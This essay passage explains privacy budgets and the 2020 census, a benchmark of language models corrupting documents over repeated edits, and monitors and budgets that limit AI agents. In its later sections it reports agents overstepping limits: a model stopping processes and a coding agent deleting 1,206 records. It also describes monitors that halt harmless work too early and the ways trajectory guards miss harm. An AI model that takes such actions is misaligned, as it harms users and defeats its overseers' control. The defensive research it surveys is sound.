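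For a simple count, an office can meet the rule by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. With an ε of 0.1, the count is off by 10 people on average, which matters in a village of 40 but not in a city of 400,000. The guarantee holds whatever other data the attacker has, and no later calculation on the published result can weaken it.

### Adding up the ε of many releases

If an office makes several releases about the same people, each with its own independent noise, the probabilities multiply. The factors e^ε therefore multiply too, which means that the values of ε add up:

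e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

This rule is called basic composition. It treats ε as a dose, with each release counted by how much it could reveal about any one person. Ten tables with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 1, and a hundred add up to 10. The sum also covers the subtraction trick, because both totals carry noise and both count towards the dose. An attacker who asks the same question a hundred times and averages the answers can shrink the noise to a tenth, but this uses a hundred times as much ε as asking once.

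Basic composition assumes that every release leaks as much as it can, and in the same direction. In practice, some of the noise points the attacker the wrong way, so the leaks partly cancel. Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, takes account of this. For k releases with the same ε, it gives a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small allowance for the chance that the loss is larger than this. The table uses a δ of one in a million.

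| Releases | ε of each | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

When there are few releases, the office can use the basic sum because it is smaller than the advanced total. With many small releases, the advanced total grows roughly with the square root of their number. A navigator on the Royal Majesty who assumed the same square-root growth would have underestimated the ship's drift, because the wind kept pushing it one way. The office generates its own noise, so it can ensure that the noise is independent.

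Both formulas hold even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, but the number of releases and the ε of each must be fixed in advance. In practice, analysts often wait for the last answer before deciding whether to continue and how much ε to use next. In 2016 Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this. One, the privacy filter, blocks any release that would push the total ε over a fixed budget. With a budget of 1, a filter that uses basic composition allows questions with ε of 0.3 and 0.5, blocks another with ε of 0.3, and would still allow one with ε of 0.2. Blocking a release reveals nothing about the data because the decision depends only on the ε values.

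A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports an upper limit on the privacy loss so far. Under basic composition, it only has to add up the losses from each question. Advanced composition gives smaller totals, but an odometer needs an extra margin to use it, because the reported limit has to hold at every moment, including one that an analyst chose based on the results. Filters do not need that margin. Justin Whitehouse and colleagues showed in 2023 that a filter can match advanced composition even when analysts choose the ε of each question as they go.

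Neither tool can count privacy losses that it does not record. If a hospital and a tax office each keep their own privacy budget, the total privacy loss for a person in both databases can reach the sum of the two budgets.

### The budget of the 2020 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2021 it set a total privacy budget (ε) of 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and the rest for housing data. More detailed tables, published later, used additional budget.

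An ε of 17.14 is a very weak guarantee. It allows one person's record to change the odds by a factor of about 28 million, so an attacker who started at a million to one against a guess could end at 28 to 1 in favour. The Bureau's test data from April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2. After data users complained about accuracy, the Bureau raised the total by 7.41, which multiplied the allowed change in the odds by more than 1,600.

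The formula describes the worst case, though, and the system did much better against a known attack. Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 method on the 2010 data and repeated their experiment. For the most exposed people, the attacker was now right about 22% of the time, hardly more often than by guessing in proportion to the block's mix. This is good evidence that the noise worked against that attack. But differential privacy was meant to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and with so large an ε it guarantees little such protection.

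Other critics found the data too noisy. Christopher Kenny and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2021 that the test data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. In Abowd and colleagues' experiment, the 2020 method reproduced only 8% of the true records in blocks with fewer than ten people, but about 76% in blocks with a thousand or more. The 2010 method reproduced 74% in the smallest blocks. Districts are made of many blocks, so the errors in individual blocks partly cancel.

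A privacy budget can be too large to guarantee much privacy and still leave the statistics for small blocks too noisy, because the Bureau divides it among billions of statistics. Dinur and Nissim's result implies that no method can avoid this conflict between privacy and accuracy while publishing so many accurate numbers. The alternatives that Abowd and colleagues tested did worse. After they swapped 5% of households, the attacker's guesses about the most exposed people were still right 97% or 98% of the time. Swapping half of all households lowered this only to between 76% and 78%, and made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did. The rules of the 1980 census, which withheld tables for small groups, would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables for redistricting.

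### The ban on noise

The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats in Congress each state gets, so the 2020 method did not give Democrats extra seats. Senator Jim Banks claimed in October 2025 that it had, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*. Steven Ruggles, one of the method's most persistent critics, told the outlet that it could not possibly have affected the state totals.

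On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all new statistical products. Under its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or merging groups. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban includes record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method either.

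A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that the order was certain to reduce detail drastically and that most mapmakers would probably find the resulting 2030 redistricting data unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials have conceded they will not be able to publish some data.

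Coarsening and withholding have the same weakness as the old rule about small groups if the Bureau applies them to one table at a time. If a table gives a block 50 residents, with 30 in one group, 17 in another and a blank for the third, any reader can work out that the blank is 3. The Bureau would have to blank a second figure and then check that no other table reveals either one. The order does not require a running total of what all the tables reveal together. The Bureau could make a rough estimate by trying to rebuild the records itself before each release, then coarsen the tables further wherever only one solution fits. Federal law still requires it to keep answers confidential, so if it takes that duty seriously, it will probably have to publish much less about small places.

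The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of households. The Bureau says it will gradually move that survey to methods the order permits and finish by 2029. For the 2030 census, it plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the Bureau will have spent years preparing for a census without added noise.

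## AI agents editing the same document many times

People often accept an AI agent's edits to a document without reading every line. The next request then starts from the edited version, so a mistake stays in the document until somebody notices it. If nobody checks, ρ is 1 in the recovery equation, as it is for metal.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when a model edits a document many times. The three Microsoft Research researchers built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, and put 19 language models through long series of edits.

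### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, Python programming and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a few pages. It also has editing tasks, usually five to ten, and some related files that the tasks do not require.

The accounting example uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The researchers first instruct the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, they instruct it to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers can measure mistakes by comparing the ledgers before and after, without writing out a correct answer. Every task in the benchmark has an inverse like this. Laban told VentureBeat that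 the models have no information about whether they are doing a task or undoing one.

For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores how well they match the original, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter matches 200 g, but 800 g does not. The researchers required each program to penalise missing content at least in proportion, so a ledger of 200 entries returned with 190 can score at most 95. If some of the 190 have wrong amounts, the score might drop to 85. Laban and colleagues would then attribute 5 of the lost points to deletion and 10 to corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong.

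The main experiment ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and always compared the result with the original document.

### Losses after 20 interactions and after 100

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
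| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test is a poor way to choose a model for a long job.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. A model that keeps a fraction r of the content on each round trip keeps r¹⁰ after ten, so it needs

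r = 0.98^(1/10) ≈ 0.998,

or 99.8% per round trip. Gemini kept 97.9% on average. It lost about 2.1% each time, ten times as much as the standard allows, although its first score of 96.8 looks close to 98. Gemini was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models were ready, 17 of the 19.

The losses slow over time. If Gemini had kept losing content at its initial rate, it would have ended at about 72. One likely reason is that most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks repeat. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it did one task and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. Models seem to make new kinds of mistakes on new kinds of tasks, and Laban and colleagues suspect that the losses would have been larger if no task had repeated.

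Slower losses still add up. Over 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after the first 20 to 58.7 at the end, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3.

Some problems that look minor at first also grow as interactions accumulate. In a test of document length, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 on 10,000-token documents after two interactions. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 and 59.9, respectively. In the main experiment, removing the irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

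### Rare failures behind a smooth average

The average scores fall smoothly, but scores in individual runs fall mostly in large drops. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by ten points or more. They attribute about 80% of the total loss to such failures, with figures for individual models ranging from 81% to 97%. On many other round trips, the models return nearly all of the document's content.

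| Model | Runs with at least one critical failure | Average points lost per run to critical failures | Average points lost per run to smaller drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55% | 26.4 | 6.3 |

(The points lost add up to more than the final loss because scores sometimes rose again.)

Gemini's average of 80.9 combines two very different groups of runs. In the 62% with no critical failure, documents lost less than five points on average. The other 38% account for the entire 19.2-point average loss from critical failures, or about 50 points per affected document.

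A document that AI agents have edited through nine round trips without a critical failure is usually still in good condition, unlike an aircraft part with metal fatigue, which weakens a little with every flight. The main danger to the document is that the next edit will ruin it. The chance that a critical failure has already happened grows with the number of edits, and for Gemini it rose from 6.5% after the first round trip to 38% after the tenth.

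Low failure rates are hard to verify. If each failure destroys half the document, an average loss of 0.2% per round trip means one failure in 250 round trips. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 750 round trips in a row without a failure.

A reactive guard suits this pattern well. It would score the document after each round trip, reject any result that had lost ten points or more, and make the model try again until it passed. If this always worked, Gemini would lose about 3 points in ten round trips instead of 22, and GPT 5.4 about 6 instead of 33. Smaller losses would still keep both below 98 on average, but the threshold would have prevented most of the damage. Users of these models lack such a guard mainly because nobody measures the loss after each edit.

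A critical failure may still consist of many small errors. A model that uses the wrong exchange rate, for example, gets every amount in a ledger wrong in one edit. The benchmark's scores also don't show which step of a round trip went wrong, because each score covers both steps.

### What a check after each edit could measure

Ordinary work usually has no inverse edit, so a guard needs another way to detect losses, and the simplest is to count words. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, recommends word-count checks for documents that should not change, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*.

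Checking a document's length can detect deletions, which cause 70% to 73% of the damage for weak models such as GPT 4o but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With these better models, most of the damage is wrong content that leaves the length about the same, so a length check can miss it.

Checking that a document follows the rules of its format can also miss errors. Accounting software can verify that the two sides of each transaction balance, but they still balance if a model changes $240 to $420 on both sides.

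Another option is to ask a second AI model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4 and compared its ratings with their own scores. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 for documents whose length had stayed within 20% of the original. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly. Each check would cost about half a cent, which most users could afford, but the checks would miss too much damage.

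A program that parses the format can do better. After a model splits a ledger by category, the new files together should contain exactly the entries of the old ledger, with the same dates, payees and amounts. A short program can verify this without merging the files again. Writing such programs takes work, but VentureBeat reports that the Microsoft team reused existing software for reading the documents in 30 of the 52 fields. Prose needs checking more, because models do worse on it, but the checks are harder to write because a sentence has no fixed parts to compare.

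### The dispute over tools

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files themselves, including the parts that should have stayed the same. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness, software that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with it, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 instead of 71.5.

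The researchers say this is partly because using tools gave the models two to five times as much text to process. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, similarly says in IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* that many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens, even if they can accept far more.

In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the harness because it lacked the tools modern coding agents have for replacing or inserting one passage without changing the rest of the file. The models could have written Python code to do the same, but GPT 5.4 wrote out files directly in about half of its edits. Laban told VentureBeat that models cannot reliably write programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. He recommends narrow tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

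Willison's objection is convincing for small edits, since an agent that replaces one line cannot damage the lines it never rewrites. It is less convincing for tasks such as splitting a ledger, where nearly every line moves and the agent would need a program that copies each entry exactly. The model might still put an entry in the wrong category, but the entry would stay intact, and merging the files would return it to the ledger. The experiment is therefore good evidence against basic general tools, but not against better ones.

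### How far the results apply

Microsoft Research has since played down the findings in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which calls the benchmark a stress test and says it does not measure whether users were satisfied or got their task done. The note puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%. It says commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification, specialised tools and human oversight, but gives no measurements of the reduction.

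The experiment's documents are only a few pages long, and results were worse for longer ones, so the losses in large files may be greater. But the simple harness probably makes the losses look larger than they would be with good tools.

It is less clear how the round trips affect the scores. They may make the scores too low, since few people would split a ledger and merge it again, and an office might make 20 edits that are all easier than these. But the scores may also be too generous. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and it judged that the model being tested had carried out only part of the instruction in 17% of them. A half-finished edit is easier to undo, so it can raise the score. The tasks also had to be precise enough to reverse, which excludes common requests such as improving the style of a report.

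The models may be the most dated part of the study. The newest one tested, GPT 5.4, came out in March 2026, and no rerun on later models appears to be public as of early October. Scores rose quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if this continues. They could still fail on larger or less familiar documents, and he thinks companies will continue to need tools made for their own files.

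### Code that still passes its tests

Python programs had an average loss of less than 1% in the experiment, according to Microsoft Research. But this result covers only programs that the models changed and then changed back, while real programs mostly grow.

Code can get worse as it grows, in a way that round trips do not measure. For example, an agent might add commands to a program one at a time, each time putting another branch into the same long function. Every version works and passes its tests, but the function gets harder to understand, so each later change takes longer and is more likely to break something. A reviewer who looks at one addition at a time might reasonably accept them all.

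If code becomes harder to change with each edit, the harm would accumulate steadily, unlike most of the loss in DELEGATE-52. Tests are a reactive guard here because they check whether the current version works, not how much harder it has become to change. A better monitor would record something like the length of the longest function or the amount of duplicated code, and compare it with an early version. Such measures are crude, since a long function may be clear, but a steady rise over 20 changes would be a good reason to reorganise the code before adding more.

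### Originals, saved versions and full reviews

The best protection for a document is a copy of the original kept where the agent cannot change it. Comparing each version only with the previous one would let small losses add up unnoticed, as the extensions to Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals did.

The original goes out of date as users ask for real changes, so the right baseline is the original plus any approved changes. If a user approves a whole new version at once, any corruption in it becomes part of the baseline. Approving changes one by one is safer, and some commenters on Hacker News recommend it. Others compare new files with earlier ones in Git, a program that stores every version. Both methods work well when an agent changes a few lines. If an agent splits or reorders the document, nearly every line shows up as changed, so the entries need sorting before the comparison.

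Saved versions also let users reverse damage that would otherwise be permanent. Greene recommends that agents save their output at each stage, so that people can trace what happened. When a reviewer finds damage, the user can return to the last good version and repeat only the edits made since. Because damage persists in later versions, the reviewer can find the last good one by checking the middle version first, then the middle of whichever half contains the first damaged version, and so on. With 20 versions, this takes about five comparisons.

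How often to do a full review depends on the failure rate and how much work would have to be repeated after a failure. Gemini had a critical failure within four interactions in 13% of runs, and within 20 interactions in 38%. Reviewing after every four interactions would limit the repeated work to four edits, but would take five reviews over 20 interactions instead of one. VentureBeat argues for human review throughout the work, because a model can perform well for several steps and then fail badly. That makes sense for a contract or a set of accounts, but a person who checks every line after every edit may save little time by delegating. For structured documents such as ledgers, it would take less work to run an automatic comparison after each edit and have a person compare the final version with the original before anyone relies on it.

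## AI agents whose separate actions each look acceptable

AI agents edit documents, send messages, run programs and spend money, often for hours with nobody watching. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for such long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), checks on single actions had failed to stop several incidents in which steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

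### What OpenAI changed after the pause

Many safety controls for AI agents are reactive guards that block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI added a monitor that judges an action together with the earlier actions in the agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of its actions and observations in a task. If the monitor finds signs that the model is overstepping a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

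OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them. A model that forgets a limit after several hours may break it even if its goal has not changed.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access, and when it wrote its account, it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

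This is weak evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI does not say how many tasks it replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught or how often they raised false alarms. The model does not behave the same way each time, so it may not have repeated the original misbehaviour in the replay. The tasks also came from known incidents, so they are a poor test of new kinds of failure. The low severity of the misses was partly luck. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on one machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

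### Combination and accumulation

An agent might read a confidential file and then email somebody outside the company. Either action may be fine alone, but together they can leak the file. This is harm by combination. Harm can also come from repetition, as when an agent sends one customer 40 reminders that would each be harmless alone. Spending, server load and widening permissions accumulate in the same way, as do the errors an agent leaves in a document it edits repeatedly.

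Removing one step shows the difference between the two. Without the email there is no leak, but 39 reminders are almost as annoying as 40. A guard against leaks therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has read, and a guard against excessive messages has to count them.

| What the agent does | Kind of harm | What the guard must record | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a confidential file, then emails an outsider | Combination | The most sensitive data read so far | Trajectory-level monitor |
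| Makes many small payments | Accumulation | Money spent so far | Budget |
| Sends one person many messages | Accumulation | Messages to that person from all agents | Budget for each recipient |
| Sends a server many requests | Accumulation with fast recovery | Recent requests | Limit on requests per minute |
| Gains one permission after another | Accumulation that makes new combinations possible | Permissions it holds now | Expiry dates and a trend monitor |

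The literature often treats these problems as one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), for example, gives two cases of the same risk: an agent that copies a database through many small queries, and one that chains different tools to extract sensitive data. A limit on the number of records read would stop the copying but could miss a chain that needed only one record.

The same work proposes signals that a trend monitor could track, such as how powerful the agent's tools are, how many data sources it touches, how often it reads sensitive data and what share of its actions need special permission. A lasting rise in these could reveal drift even when every action follows the rules.

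### Predicting a leak before it happens

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to cause a violation in its next few steps. The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at the mild level. If it then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email, it reaches the violated level.

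SafetyDrift keeps maximums rather than running totals, so an agent that has read one confidential file has the same record as an agent that has read a thousand. This works for leaks but would not limit total spending.

The researchers estimated from recorded runs how often agents move between levels. From the mild level, an agent has a 74% chance of staying there on the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation on the next step is 7%. An agent at the mild level therefore reaches a violation within two steps with a probability of

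0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Repeating the calculation gives about 46% within five steps. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the result passes a threshold. The five-step probability from the mild level is 85% in communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging it is below 5% from any level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in simulated workplaces, of which 38 contained a violation.

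| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| AI model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs.

The type of task alone could explain most of this success. Of the 357 runs that the researchers collected for training and testing, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at any action, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), almost the same rates as SafetyDrift's. SafetyDrift's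 alarms are better timed, because it waits until the agent has reached risky data or tools, but the test does not show that it can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones within the same type of task.

The labels may also overcount violations. SafetyDrift does not read the emails, so an agent that removed private details before sending a summary could still count as having leaked them, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge.

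*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written rules with a neural network. The network compresses the agent's trajectory into a fixed-size summary and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for harm from the action itself and one for harm the trajectory seems to be approaching. DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps, partly with an exponentially weighted moving average, so several weak warnings in a row can be enough to pause the agent. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

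Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift's data. They then used the same thresholds on three other collections of agent tasks.

| Test collection | Unsafe runs in which it intervened | False alarms on safe runs | Average lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.63 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.61 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.27 |
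| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.33 |

The three other collections mostly contain attacks that do their harm in one step, so an alarm could seldom come long before the harm. The rise in false alarms is more worrying, since AgentDojo's rate is eight times SafetyDrift's. An alarm limit that suits one kind of work may be far too sensitive for another. The low rate on SafetyDrift is also uncertain. Judging by the percentages, its test set seems to have had only about 27 safe runs, so 3.7% would be a single false alarm.

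The best evidence for DreamGuard is a live test with 100 tasks. Without a guard, the agent avoided harm in 9 of the 48 unsafe tasks and completed 49 of the 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it avoided harm in 35 and completed 47. The guard therefore prevented most of the harm and barely reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, although the agent still failed to avoid harm in 13 unsafe tasks.

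### Stopping at the right time

A monitor that stops an agent at the first slight sign of risk will prevent many harms but also much of the work. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 1,139 trajectories, each marked at the earliest warning and at the point of no return. A monitor reads the trajectory turn by turn and should stop it between the two marks. In one example, the warning comes when the system labels some files as critical assets, and the point of no return is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation.

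Of the 16 AI models tested as monitors, GPT-4o did best, stopping the agent in this window and naming the right kind of hazard in 40.7% of trajectories. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of trajectories and too late in 0.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped it too early in 64%.

In one trajectory, Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted a cooking task when the oil reached 250°F (about 121°C), a normal temperature when heating oil. The marked hazard, splattering, came three rounds later.

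Sun and colleagues also replaced alarming words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones. This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops, about one in six, into the right window. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each had 27 or fewer such corrections. The researchers conclude that these models depend more on alarming words, but the low counts could also mean that the models stopped early for other reasons. The counts would support the conclusion if the models failed to stop at all once the words were gone.

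The benchmark has other limits. An AI model wrote the trajectories. Every trajectory contains a hazard, so the results do not show how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work. GPT-4o made the initial labels, which may have helped it rank first, although human reviewers agreed with 90% of them. The researchers did not test the leading models of mid-2026, which may have better timing.

The value of an early warning also depends on how fast the agent works. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, SafetyDrift's 3.7-step warning gives a person 37 seconds to understand the alert and react. A monitor that pauses the agent automatically, as OpenAI's can, makes even a short warning useful.

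### Budgets for spending, deletions and permissions

A guard needs to track the total across an agent's actions to catch harm that accumulates. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends separate budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and risk. When a budget runs out, a fixed rule makes the agent stop, ask a person or undo its work.

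Suppose that a company has an agent that handles customer complaints. The table shows one hypothetical day.

| Resource | Limit per action | Largest action | Number of actions | Day's total | Daily budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $200 | $180 | 64 | $7,040 | $5,000 |
| Records deleted | 100 | 80 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Messages to one customer | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Server time for queries | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 900 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |

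Every action passes its own limit, but three of the four totals are over budget. If each refund were $110, a check on the running total would allow the first 45 and block the 46th, which would bring the total to $5,060. Because the budgets are separate, unused server time can't offset the extra messages.

The budget should count the amount of harm rather than the number of actions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that deleted the records of 1,206 executives on the ninth day of a project. Because one command can delete thousands of records, a limit on delete commands might not have helped, but a limit on deleted records could have if the guard had checked the number before the command ran.

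The timing of the count matters for other resources too. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a test in which the system halted a runaway agent after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its budget of 40,000. This suggests that the system counted tokens only after the agent had used them. Such an overrun is minor for tokens but could be serious for payments. Mohammadi's ledger, described earlier, avoids this by reserving the money before each order goes out.

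Permissions need a different kind of limit because an agent can use each one repeatedly until somebody withdraws it. If an agent gains two permissions a day and each expires after a week, it never holds more than 14. Without expiry dates, it would hold 730 after a year. The number of possible pairs would rise from 91 to about 266,000, creating many more chances for harm from combined permissions.

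### Harm without a common unit

Refunds can be totalled in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for adding up different kinds of harm, such as a leaked address and a deleted file. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use written rules and an AI model to score the harm of each step in points, and the total counts against one budget for the whole task. Before an action, their system samples several possible outcomes, averages their harm scores with more weight on the worst ones, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget.

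With the model Llama3-70B, the system cut the success rate of direct attacks on the agent's instructions from 88% to 44%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 46% to 14%. But these tests used deliberate attacks rather than many small harms, so they do not show that the shared budget limits cumulative harm. A company would also struggle to set the budget, because a point has no meaning outside the scoring system.

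In Mohammadi's simulation, scoring each order at half the correct amount made losses exceed the company's tolerance in 32% of runs. Scoring at four times the correct amount let only 5% of the proposed spending go ahead. Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side, since a manager will notice blocked orders sooner than a hidden overspend. He also suggests separate budgets for harms that people cannot convert into money, such as data exposure and reputational damage.

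A single total can also hide a serious failure in one area. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a guard that allowed errors in up to 10% of the fields an agent fills in when using a tool. Only 2.9% of all fields had errors, but these included every field that the attackers had targeted. A separate limit for the targeted fields reduced their error rate to zero. However, an agent could reach 90% of each of five separate limits without triggering any of them.

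Some limits called budgets are trigger thresholds. The survey of network agents defines its risk budget as the highest acceptable probability that a single change breaks a rule. If that probability is 1% and the risks are independent, an agent that makes 100 changes in a day has a 63% chance of breaking a rule at least once. To keep the day's total risk below 1%, the guard would have to add up the probabilities and stop the agent when the sum reached 1%.

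### Totals split across sessions and agents

A per-session budget resets whenever the user opens a new session. Daily budgets have the same problem because they reset every day. When Mohammadi simulated an attacker who spread purchases over three budget periods, 72% of the campaign got through. A single budget covering all three periods either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

Some systems deliberately let the total fade. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, keeps 70% of a session's risk score from one user message to the next, so less than 3% of an early warning remains after ten messages. The score stops fading if any of three warning signs has appeared. Fading is sensible for suspicion, which should weaken if nothing else happens, but it would be a poor way to count payments, because later messages don't reduce the amount already spent.

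Agents can also start other agents as helpers. If an agent with $100 left tells five helpers that $100 is available, each can stay within that limit while together they spend $500. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) credits earlier work with observing that an ordinary number makes a poor budget because programs can copy it. The usual remedy, which *Agent Contracts* enforces, is to divide the budget so that the helpers' shares total no more than the original.

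*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) sketches a proof that such a division keeps total use within the original budget however many times the agents retry, provided every retry draws on the same budget as the first attempt. An agent may still pay twice without exceeding its limit if the first payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. To prevent this, the receiving system has to recognise the repeated request.

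These methods work within one system. If the sales, billing and support agents can each send a customer three messages, the customer can receive nine. The company needs to keep one message count per customer across departments, just as a radiation worker has one dose record that covers all their employers. Separate companies seldom share such records, so a customer's total can reach the sum of their limits, as happens with separate privacy budgets.

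Adding up actions across agents is especially important because agents often make the same mistake at the same time. Mohammadi examined public test records in which agents working on different tasks had read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that read a given instruction took the same external action.

### Warnings that people learn to dismiss

Systems that use monitors and budgets often leave the final decision to a person. In Mohammadi's simulation, purchases nearly stopped once the budget ran out. Letting an authority approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of the later purchases and added $75,000 of approved exposure. This protects the company only if the person approving the orders examines each request.

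People who review an agent's actions one at a time often approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, without running the command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

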